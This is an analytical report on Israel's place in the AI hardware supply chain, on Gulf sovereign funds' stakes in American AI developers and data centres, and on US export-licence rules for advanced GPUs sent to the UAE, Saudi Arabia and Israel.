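Nvidia agreed in 2019 to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, outbidding Intel, and completed the purchase in 2020. It had previously sold GPUs and relied on Mellanox and other companies to connect the servers. The purchase let it design the processor, network card and switch together and sell them as one system.

The Israeli teams' products include the ConnectX network cards, the BlueField processors that manage a server's network and storage traffic, and two families of network switches, Quantum for InfiniBand and Spectrum for the more common Ethernet. CTech's *The industrial AI revolution is here* describes the main work of Nvidia's Israeli research centre as communication between AI chips, including those inside the same server. The former Mellanox engineers also designed Israel-1, a supercomputer that Nvidia announced in 2023. Silicon UK reported that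 it cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would serve as a testbed for Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet system for AI.

A newer product, Spectrum-XGS, links distant data centres so that they can work on one job. This could matter to the UAE, which may spread most of its Abu Dhabi campus over several sites. Developers would still have to arrange their training runs around the delay that distance causes, which Spectrum-XGS cannot remove.

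Michael Kagan, Nvidia's chief technology officer and a founder of Mellanox, told a conference in Tel Aviv in November 2026 that every Nvidia chip is either designed entirely in Israel or has Israeli teams involved (Wrobel, *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*). The claim is hard to judge, since "involved" could mean anything from leading a project to testing one part. The networking chips are clearly among those designed entirely in Israel. JNS's *NVIDIA to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs across Israeli AI data centers* puts Nvidia's Israeli workforce at more than 6,000, and Nvidia plans a campus in Kiryat Tivon for about 10,000.

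Developers can train large models without this equipment. The engineers behind Apertus, a Swiss language model, used Slingshot, a network made by the American company HPE. They had to do a lot of tuning, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication was the main bottleneck once the system was stable. Meta connects more than 100,000 GPUs over Ethernet with its own communication software, which shortened training steps by up to 12 percent compared with Nvidia's software. Google links its AI processors with its own network. In 2025 Broadcom, an American chipmaker, began shipping an Ethernet switch chip with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, the same as Nvidia's Spectrum-6.

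Losing the Israeli teams would delay Nvidia's next products and disrupt customers who had planned around them. The industry would probably recover within a few years, because other suppliers already sell at scale.

### Amazon, Intel, Tower and the inspection firms

Amazon bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015, reportedly for about $350 million. Annapurna's teams in Israel and Austin, Texas, design Amazon's server processors and Trainium, its chip for training AI. In October 2025 Amazon said that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Israeli engineers therefore contribute to at least two of the hardware systems behind frontier models. Anthropic also uses Google's processors and Nvidia's GPUs, so it could move its work elsewhere at some expense. Amazon would find it harder to replace Annapurna, because the unit gives it an alternative to paying Nvidia's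 prices.

Israel's chip factories matter less. Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat has made general-purpose processors, some of which are used alongside GPUs in AI servers. Intel makes similar chips in the United States, and server builders can also choose processors from AMD or Nvidia. In 2023 the Israeli government promised Intel a $3.2 billion grant towards a $25 billion expansion in Kiryat Gat. Intel halted the project the next year, after its finances worsened.

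Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company, makes specialised chips with older manufacturing methods. Its most useful products for AI are silicon photonics chips, which turn electrical signals into light so that fibres can carry them between racks. Demand for these chips grows as more large clusters are built. But Tower also has factories in the United States and Japan, and GlobalFoundries and TSMC make silicon photonics chips too.

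The inspection firms work one step earlier. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and a fault in an early one can ruin everything built on top of it. Nova, in Rehovot, makes instruments that measure the thickness and composition of the layers. Camtek, in Migdal HaEmek, inspects the tiny connections that join a processor to its memory. The American equipment makers Applied Materials and KLA also develop inspection machines in Israel. None of the four has a monopoly like ASML's. KLA and the American firm Onto Innovation compete with Nova and Camtek, and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech competes with Applied Materials. A factory still cannot switch suppliers quickly, because it tests each instrument for months on its own production process before relying on it.

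The government's August 2026 plan includes an effort to attract a much more advanced factory, one that works at 5 nanometres or below, according to the National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (2026). Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produce such chips in large volumes, so Israel would have to persuade one of them to come, and Intel's halted expansion is not encouraging. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes plans for Fort Foundry One, a joint American-Israeli industrial park in the Negev desert for computing and chip production. The United States would lease the 4,000-acre site, which would give Washington a direct role in the project.

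### Work in Israel, control elsewhere

The location of these teams gives the Israeli state limited power over frontier AI. Nova, Camtek and Tower are Israeli companies directly subject to Israeli law, but the more important units belong to Nvidia and Amazon, whose managers in the United States decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's switch chips in Taiwan, an Israeli export ban could delay new designs but would not stop production of existing ones.

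Israel licenses exports of technology with military uses. A company that develops something with a grant from the Israel Innovation Authority also needs the Authority's consent to move the know-how abroad, and usually has to pay for it. This consent rule does not cover work that Nvidia or Amazon funds itself, which today is nearly all of their work. The government could pass stricter laws, but these would hurt an industry that employs 12 percent of the country's workers and produces 20 percent of its GDP, according to Innovation Authority figures in Business Standard's *Nvidia announces massive build-out of AI infrastructure in Israel*.

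The engineers are a stronger source of influence. Nvidia could not quickly replace several thousand people who have designed its networks for years, so it has good reason to listen to the Israeli government's requests. That may help Israel get a campus or an early delivery of GPUs. It is unlikely to give Israel a say in how American developers test their models, because both sides know that after a serious quarrel Nvidia would hire elsewhere and many of the engineers could follow.

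China hosts none of these teams but has had more formal power over them than Israel has. Nvidia needed approval from China's competition regulator to buy Mellanox and accepted conditions on its sales there. In 2025 the regulator accused Nvidia of breaking those conditions. Intel gave up its planned purchase of Tower in 2023 because China had not approved it. China had this power because both buyers wanted access to its market, which is much larger than Israel's.

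Israel has firmer control over the data centres in the country because they need its electricity. In July 2026 the Electricity Authority stopped issuing grid permits to new data centres for 140 days. Applications had reached 27 GW, about three times the country's average consumption. The grid operator, Noga, had already approved more than 1.5 GW, which it said used up the system's capacity until 2035, according to Globes' *Regulator makes future of server farms in Israel uncertain*.

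The Authority and the National AI Directorate, the prime minister's office for AI policy, then began to draft stricter terms. Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026) describes a guarantee of about NIS 2 million per megawatt, which the developer gets back with the building permit, and a review of each project by the Directorate. The developer of a 100 MW project would have to put up about NIS 200 million, which should discourage speculative applications. The state could use the review to ask for something in return, such as computing time for universities, though the reported terms include no such demand.

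### A target of 300,000 GPUs

Israel's official goal for domestic computing power appeared to triple between June and November 2026. A work plan from May had promised academia and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced GPUs a year from 2027 to 2032. In June a government resolution set a goal of 100,000 processors, and the August plan repeated that goal, with an initial 5,000. On 9 November Erez Askal, the Directorate's head, gave a target of about 300,000, with 100,000 for academia, government services, defence and start-ups, and 200,000 for technology companies and commercial data centres.

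JNS's *Israel's national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026) reported a target of 100,000 from the same speech. The most likely explanation is that the older goal is now the domestic part of the new one, and that Askal added the private data centres that companies were already planning.

Askal also said that Israel needs about 2 GW of electricity for AI, data centres and chip factories, and Wrobel reports that it currently has about 1.5 GW. The 1.5 GW figure is close to the total capacity of the data-centre connections Noga has approved, and most of those data centres have not been built yet. Before Nebius and the American cloud company Crusoe arrived, the country's data centres totalled only about 200 MW.

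The state has committed no money for its part of the plan. Wrobel puts the plan's cost at $2 billion to $5 billion a year. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors would cost $13.5 billion, at $135,000 each. Officials are reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more GPUs for government and academic use and leave the rest to private companies. By the newspaper's count, this is the fourth national AI plan in seven years. In the previous one, a commission under Jacob Nagel asked for 60,000 GPUs within two years. Askal's plan came out during an election campaign, and the Directorate is waiting for the next government to decide on it.

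### What the four operators have promised

The private part of the target looks much more likely to be met. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel in phases through 2030. The table gives each company's commitment as of that date.

| Operator | Commitment | Sites | Already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS AI (Israeli) | 30,240 Rubin GPUs in 2027; plans 100,000 GPUs in total by 2029 | Its own data centres | 4,000 Blackwell GPUs in Beit Yehoshua |
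| Nebius (Dutch) | Tens of thousands of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs; more than 200 MW contracted | Rented, including Modi'in, Beit Shemesh and Bnei Reem | 4,000 Blackwell GPUs in Modi'in |
| Crusoe (American) | Tens of thousands of Rubin GPUs; about 150 MW leased | Rented, in Afula, Haifa and near Rahat | None reported |
| Highrise AI (owned by the bitcoin miner Hut 8) | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, number unpublished | To be rented from Kardan, an Israeli developer | None reported |

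Globes' *Crusoe to invest $10b in data centers in Israel* reports that Crusoe's share is at least 45,000 GPUs. Crusoe's 10 MW in Haifa should start in the second quarter of 2027, and its 58 MW near Rahat should follow in two halves by early 2028. Globes' *Mega Or to provide data center services to Nebius* reports that Nebius was due to receive 80 MW between the third quarter of 2026 and early 2027. In November, Nebius exercised an option to lease another 67 MW, for delivery by mid-2028.

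About a third of the 200,000 GPUs are less certain, because SDS has set a date for 30,240 and only plans the other 70,000. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* puts the whole plan at 450 to 500 MW, which also looks too low for 200,000 GPUs. Crusoe's leases work out at 3.3 kW per Rubin GPU, the same as Humain's contract in Saudi Arabia. At that rate, SDS's first batch needs about 100 MW, and Crusoe's 150 MW and Nebius's 200 MW bring the total to 450 MW. All 200,000 GPUs, most of them Rubins, would need 600 MW or more. Globes also reports more than 150,000 GPUs plus tens of thousands of ordinary processors, while Nvidia's figure of 200,000 is for GPUs alone. A cautious reading is therefore that about 150,000 GPUs are contracted and the rest are intended.

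The halt in grid permits could affect SDS most. It has requested connections of 180 to 875 MW at each of four sites, and Globes expects only one or two of the sites to be built. The halt was still in place when Nvidia made its announcement.

Far less is running today. Globes describes the plan as a twentyfold increase in GPUs for local AI, which implies about 10,000 now. The two clusters of 4,000 GPUs each account for most of them. Nvidia also has 30 MW of server laboratories in Mevo Carmel for its own engineers.

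The Israeli government rents its main civilian AI computer, the national supercomputer, from the Dutch company Nebius. The machine is part of Nebius's 8 MW site in Modi'in. Globes gives two sizes for it: about 1,000 Blackwell GPUs from a budget of NIS 160 million, and an estimated 4,000 leased from Nebius. The larger number equals the entire deployment that Nebius (2025) announced for start-ups, companies and researchers, so the smaller one is probably closer to the state's share.

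SDS's first 30,240 Rubins would be a large addition even if nothing else arrived. By power alone, they equal at least 60,000 H100s, nearly four times the cluster that trained Llama 3.1. A developer could train a large model on them if SDS put them in one place. SDS says it wants global AI firms as customers, and there is local demand too, since Jewish News reports that some Israeli AI companies have moved work abroad because they lacked computing power at home.

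All four deals are private. In Saudi Arabia a state company buys the GPUs, while the Israeli government is not part of the announcement and has secured no share of the capacity. Nvidia's plan could supply the 200,000 GPUs that Askal set aside for commercial data centres in his target. Universities, public services, defence and start-ups would still lack the 100,000 meant for them, except for any capacity they can afford to rent.

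### The Directorate's warning

In his November speech, Askal predicted that energy, water and hospital systems would run on AI within five to seven years. He warned that Israel could not count on other countries for lasting access to models, and that foreign companies have their own interests. "If it's not your AI, you have no control over your country," he said. He proposed building Israeli capacity at every level, from electricity and GPUs to a national model.

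In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily restricted access to its most powerful models, including Mythos, to comply with an order from the US Department of Commerce. More GPUs in Israel would not have helped customers who lost access, because Anthropic holds the model weights. Nadav Cohen, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, says of the Nvidia plan in Wrobel's *Nvidia and partners to deploy over 200,000 AI chips at data centers* that more independence in computing power is necessary but does not give a country control over the other parts of AI.

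Local GPUs would protect Israel if it also had a model it could keep running. Several developers publish their models' weights, and a hospital or water company that has downloaded them needs no further permission to use them. Running these models takes fewer GPUs than the national target suggests. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs, and 5,000 GPUs would fill 625 such servers. Those servers could plausibly support many essential services, though with weaker models than the best American ones. Askal's worry about hospitals and power stations is therefore a good argument for the first 5,000 GPUs, provided the state controls them. The case for 300,000 has to rest on attracting industry and training large models, and for those purposes Israel would still depend on Nvidia for the chips and on Washington for permission to keep buying them.

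## What does Gulf money buy in the AI companies?

Gulf states have bought small shares in the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and larger ones in companies that own data centres. The shares have risen greatly in value but carry few votes. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company with the widest holdings, probably owns a little over 1 percent of Anthropic, whose founders and an independent trust hold most of the formal power. An investor can still influence a company that expects to need more money or a place to run its models, though how much is disputed.

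### How oil and gas income reaches the funds

Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, pays royalties, taxes and dividends to the government, which passes part of the surplus to its investment funds. One of these funds, Mubadala, founded MGX with G42 in 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for MGX to 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who also controls G42, chairs MGX.

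Some of MGX's money comes from investors in North America, Asia and Europe, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. An MGX stake therefore does not belong entirely to Abu Dhabi, though MGX chooses the investments.

Qatar's gas money takes a shorter route to AI companies than Saudi Arabia's oil money. The Qatari state sells natural gas and places its surplus with the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which buys shares itself. In Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco pays the state, and the state funds PIF, which also collects dividends on its own Aramco shares. PIF then finances the AI company Humain. Now that Aramco owns almost half of Humain, some oil money also goes directly from Aramco to Humain.

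### Shares, loans and orders

A share in an AI developer is a claim on the value of the whole company, including models it has not made yet, and gives the holder as much say as its voting rights allow. A share in a data-centre company earns money from rent, whichever developer turns out to have the best model. A large enough owner can also help decide where the company builds and which tenants it accepts.

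In project finance, investors and banks put money into a company that exists only for one site, and the rent it collects pays them back. Lenders usually have a claim on the buildings and equipment if the borrower fails to pay, but no say over a tenant's models. Humain's plan to borrow against its customers' contracts works similarly.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy chips or computing time. Humain's orders from Nvidia and AMD give it no ownership of either company, although a large customer can expect some attention from its supplier. Announcements often combine all of these sums into a single "investment" figure, which makes a fund's ownership of the AI companies look larger than it is.

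### What the funds hold in three developers

The table covers investments by state funds and state companies. Most sums in the second column are totals for whole funding rounds, which included many other investors. A dash means no amount is public.

| Date | Company and deal | Gulf state investor | Investor's own amount | Rights disclosed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, $6.6bn round | MGX | – | None | Official |
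| 2025 | OpenAI, round at a $300bn valuation | MGX | – | None | Official |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, sale of employees' shares at $500bn | MGX | – | None | Unnamed sources |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI, $122bn round at $852bn | MGX | – | Co-lead investor | Official |
| Dec 2024 | xAI, Series C round | QIA, Oman Investment Authority | – | None | Press |
| Jan 2026 | xAI, $20bn Series E round | MGX, QIA, Humain | Humain $3bn | None | Official |
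| Mar 2024 | Anthropic, shares sold by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | Mubadala | About $500m | Shares without votes | Court filing |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic, round at $183bn | QIA | – | None | Official |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, $30bn Series G round at $380bn | MGX, QIA | – | MGX a co-lead investor | Official |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, $65bn Series H round at $965bn | MGX, QIA | – | None | Press |
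| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, stock market listing at $1.5tn | MGX | – | One vote per ordinary share | Press |

MGX has invested in OpenAI more often than the table shows. Its March 2026 purchase was its fifth follow-on investment, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), so it must have bought shares at least six times. The law firm Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* calls MGX a "significant investor" in the 2024 round, and The National (2025) reports a "major" investment at the $300 billion valuation, but neither gives the amount MGX invested.

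"Co-lead" is a vague title. Anthropic named five co-leads for its February round, while QIA (2026) names two other investors, GIC and Coatue, as the leads. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, but with seven firms named as leads or co-leads, it is impossible to tell who negotiated what. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also joined the next round. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the Abu Dhabi Investment Council as another backer.

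SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, so the Gulf stakes in xAI are now stakes in SpaceX. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, according to EnterpriseAM, or about a fifth of the combined company. Humain's stake of a little over 1 percent of xAI, bought for $3 billion, became roughly a quarter of a percent of SpaceX.

Private Gulf investors also hold shares. According to Fortune (2026), Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding was an early investor in xAI, and the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2022. The founder of the Dubai property developer Damac says he made as much from Anthropic in under two years as in 30 years of business.

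### What 1 percent of a developer means

Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of OpenAI shares at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion:

$10bn ÷ $852bn = 1.17%, or about 1.2%

The $852 billion valuation is post-money, so it includes the new investors' $122 billion. Dividing by the pre-round value of $730 billion would give 1.4 percent, which is too high because it leaves out the shares bought with the new money.

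MGX probably spent less than $10 billion in that round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and that Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. That leaves $12 billion for everyone else. According to OpenAI (2026), more than $3 billion came from individuals, so MGX and about two dozen other institutions shared less than $9 billion. This fits Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), which cites unnamed sources for a combined total of about $10 billion from the venture investors. Even if MGX had supplied the whole $9 billion, it would have bought 1.1 percent of OpenAI. Its earlier purchases, at much lower valuations, could add to that stake.

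MGX's stake in Anthropic can be estimated in a similar way. Fitzgerald puts MGX's unrealised gain (the rise in value of shares it has not sold) at roughly $20 billion. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83 a share, and about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close of $97.17, going by the prices in The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026). That gain is 1.1 to 1.3 percent of those values. The stake must be somewhat larger, because its value also includes what MGX paid for the shares.

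A 1.2 percent stake is close to what each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns, about 1.4 percent, but the co-founders have far more power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that one special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9 percent, so 1.2 percent of the ordinary shares carries about 0.6 percent of the vote. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board, and ordinary shareholders have no vote on those seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, concludes that this structure has insulated Anthropic from investor pressure.

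OpenAI and xAI also give outside investors little formal control. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Musk has long held a large majority of SpaceX's votes.

### How a small shareholder can still have influence

An investor with few votes can negotiate other rights, such as a board seat, which gives it early knowledge of plans and a chance to argue against them. Some contracts also let an investor veto a sale of the company or an issue of new shares, or guarantee it regular financial information. No such rights for a Gulf fund appear in the announcements of the investments above, though private contracts could contain them.

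American law gives the Gulf funds a reason not to ask for more than a financial stake. A US government committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can examine even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a part in important decisions. An investor who accepts purely financial terms has a better chance of avoiding a long review.

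The prospect of further investment may matter more than any of these rights. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to 10 percent of the enlarged company, the 1.17 percent holding in the example would shrink to 1.06 percent. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the fund would have to spend another $1.2 billion to keep its original share. OpenAI would want to know well in advance who would buy the new shares. An investor that has joined every recent round is valuable to the company, and managers may avoid annoying that investor before the next one.

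Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to do one or the other, regardless of how much voting power Amazon has. No Gulf investor is publicly known to have set a comparable condition.

Computing contracts create a stronger tie. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic that also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has a class of shares without ordinary votes, held mainly by such business partners. These partners can still do serious harm by cutting off or delaying thousands of chips. A Gulf fund that owned a developer's main data centre would have similar power, but using it would risk lawsuits and the loss of its best tenant.

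### Data centres in America and France

Gulf funds have bought into American data centres on a large scale. MGX, SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI were the founding investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre programme, which President Trump announced in January 2025. There is no official figure for MGX's contribution.

The largest purchase is Aligned Data Centers, an American company with more than 5 GW of operating and planned capacity across the Americas. MGX and its partners, including BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed in October 2025 to buy it for about $40 billion. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that they have completed the purchase and that a further $5 billion has followed. Aligned's 5 GW matches the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus, but it is spread across many sites, some of them only planned. MGX also holds a stake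 in the North American business of Vantage, another data center operator.

Mubadala's asset-management arm co-led a $1.4 billion funding round in October 2025 for Crusoe, the cloud company that built OpenAI's first Stargate site in Texas. Crusoe is also due to install GPUs in Israel, so some Emirati money is indirectly helping to fund Israel's computing power. QIA has played a smaller part in the American data-centre boom, through a partnership of more than $3 billion with the investment firm Blue Owl.

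These stakes bring Gulf funds closer to the developers' daily needs than shares in the developers do, but MGX controls Aligned jointly with Microsoft and Nvidia. Both depend on good relations with American AI companies and would be very unlikely to let MGX use the sites to put pressure on one. The sites are also in the United States, where the government could force a foreign owner to sell.

MGX is a partner in a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with the French state bank Bpifrance, the French model developer Mistral and Nvidia. The original plan, from May 2025, was for 1.4 GW, opening from 2028. Varghese now puts the planned size at up to 3 GW, with priority access for Mistral. At the $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt given earlier, the original plan would cost $45 billion to $70 billion, and 3 GW would cost $96 billion to $150 billion. MGX's whole $49 billion fund would not cover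 the larger plan, so the partners will need loans and other investors.

Owning a share of a campus may bring an investor little computing power for its own use. MGX would help pay for the campus and earn a return, but Mistral, a French company, would have priority access to the GPUs. France gets a large site it might have struggled to finance alone, and Abu Dhabi gets a role in Europe's AI industry that does not depend entirely on American developers.

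### The dispute over taking the money

Anthropic has changed its practice more visibly than its rivals. When FTX's stake in the company was for sale in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. Mubadala bought part of the stake, but the money went to FTX's creditors, not Anthropic.

In July 2025, *WIRED* published an internal message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei accepted this would enrich "dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

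He argued that Gulf investors had $100 billion or more to offer and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wanted purely financial investment and still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because they would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain. QIA invested two months later, and MGX joined as a co-lead investor in February 2026.

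Anthropic needed outside capital. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure, and its revenue was $4.6 billion. Its commitments now total close to $800 billion over the coming decade, or about $80 billion a year, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The Middle East Institute argues that the United States as a whole needs the Gulf's capital and energy to expand its computing power.

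It is less clear that the capital had to come from the Gulf. Institutions other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together supplied at most 7 percent of OpenAI's $122 billion round, and MGX was only one of them. Anthropic's dependence on Gulf capital has also fallen quickly. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026. It raised another $81.3 billion from its listing in November. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, not far below the average commitment. If MGX or QIA refused to invest again, it would now be an inconvenience.

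OpenAI is in a weaker position. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, when Anthropic made a small operating profit, and OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027. It also has yet to sign a lease in Abu Dhabi with G42. The man who controls G42 also chairs MGX, so he can discuss OpenAI's next funding round, its lease and the UAE's security policy, while most investors can discuss only the funding round.

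The case against taking Gulf money starts from this kind of overlap. Amodei conceded in the 2025 message that the implicit promise of future rounds could give investors some soft power. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without accepting other demands, and holding firm if investors made any. Critics can reply that holding firm gets harder with every round. A company that has planned its spending around an investor's next contribution has more to lose by refusing, and may drop a policy the investor would dislike before anyone asks. Amodei's change of mind gives this argument some support, because Anthropic relaxed its standards about whose money to take in order to keep up with competitors, without any investor having to demand it.

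The funds, however, also depend on the companies and on Washington. Fitzgerald reports that MGX plans to put up to 80 percent of its portfolio in the United States, where the government can block purchases and freeze assets. The UAE has also promised to invest there partly in return for access to chips, so a quarrel with a leading developer could endanger that access as well as its shares. Because MGX backs rival developers, it has less need to control any one of them, but it could also move its next investment to a competitor if one disappointed it.

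### Has an investor changed a safety decision?

None of the reporting on these investments describes a Gulf fund changing a developer's decision about safety, such as whether to release a model or how to test it. The nearest case of investor disagreement over such a decision concerns Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Agencies including the State and Treasury departments then stopped using its products.

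Fortune (2026) found Anthropic's investors divided. Some welcomed the public support the company had gained, and one, Patrick Hable, said Amodei had done the right thing even if it hurt the business. Anthropic kept to its refusal, although the dispute had cost it government customers and, as a private company, it still needed new investors. About three months later, at the end of May, it raised $65 billion from investors including MGX and QIA.

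The episode suggests that a developer can take an expensive decision on principle and still raise money. It is a weak test of Gulf influence, because the demand came from the American government and many customers applauded the refusal. A stronger test would be a safety rule that directly hurt a Gulf investor's interests. For instance, if OpenAI decided not to place its most capable models in Abu Dhabi because the site was not secure enough, it would be refusing its host, its landlord and one of its regular investors.

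## How do these states get permission to buy American chips?

Sending advanced American GPUs to a buyer in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar requires permission from the US Department of Commerce, normally an export licence. Sending them to a buyer in Israel normally does not. Since 10 July 2026, the UAE's government, G42, G42's cloud company Core42 and eight American companies have been allowed to import GPUs into the UAE without a licence. For G42 and Core42, this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government extends it.

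### Which chips need a licence, and who applies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover chips above a certain speed. BIS measures that speed as total processing performance (TPP): the chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

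989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP

The stricter of two control classes covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip's performance is high for its area. The other class covers somewhat slower data-centre chips. The GB300, the Blackwell chip planned for Abu Dhabi, has a TPP of at least 36,000 (4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers). Servers that contain such chips need the same permission.

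TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but American law applies to a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi because the regulations cover foreign products made with American software or factory equipment. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS extended the regulations in January 2025 to covered chips made anywhere in the world with such software or equipment.

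The exporter, usually Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company moving its own equipment, applies for the licence. The application names the buyer, the recipient and the end user, and explains what the chips are for. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials look at the buyer's links with China, the risk of diversion and the security of the site. They can refuse, approve a smaller number or attach conditions, such as regular reports and limits on who may use the chips. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a laborious process that can take months.

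Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on the destination. BIS places the closest US export-control partners in Group A:5 and other friendly states, including Israel, in A:6. The D groups hold countries of concern, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. China is in D:5. Since November 2023, the covered chips have needed a licence for any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in D:4, as the UAE was until July 2026. Israel is also in D:4 but is exempt from this requirement because it is in A:6. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the requirement applied to about 40 countries before BIS extended it in November 2026.

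A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by opening a data centre in Dubai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed this after exporters asked whether the requirement still held.

The table shows what each country's buyers needed in each period. BIS issued the diffusion rule in the second row in January 2025 but never enforced it.

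| Period | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Diffusion rule, as written | Licence, with a national limit | Licence, with a national limit | Licence, with a national limit |
| May 2025 to July 2026 | Licence, under an agreement between governments | Licence, with an agreement from November 2025 | No licence |
| From 10 July 2026 | No licence for listed buyers; licence for others | Licence | No licence |

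### An order for Abu Dhabi under the 2023 rule

Suppose G42 wants to buy 35,000 GB300s, the number Washington eventually approved. At 2.3 kW each, the figure calculated earlier from Humain's contract, the chips would need about 80 MW, or two-fifths of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The GB300 did not exist in 2023, so for the earlier periods the example uses older chips with the same total computing power.

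The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those controls, and from 17 November 2023 the Gulf states needed licences too. There was no published limit that would have blocked G42's order, and no deadline for deciding on it. Semafor reports that earlier administrations feared advanced technology could leak to China through the UAE. G42 had used Huawei equipment but later removed it.

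Completed deliveries were small by comparison. Microsoft, which invested in G42 in 2024, later said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. An A100 has about 5,000 TPP, so together these had roughly the computing power of 3,000 GB300s, less than a tenth of the order.

### The diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration replaced this country-by-country approach with a worldwide one, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the framework's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations that accepted security conditions. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other embargoed states remained barred, and most other countries, including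 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Israel, would each be limited to a national allowance. This was a clear demotion for Israel, which had previously needed no licence.

The basic allowance was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. In GB300s it was much less:

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 22,000

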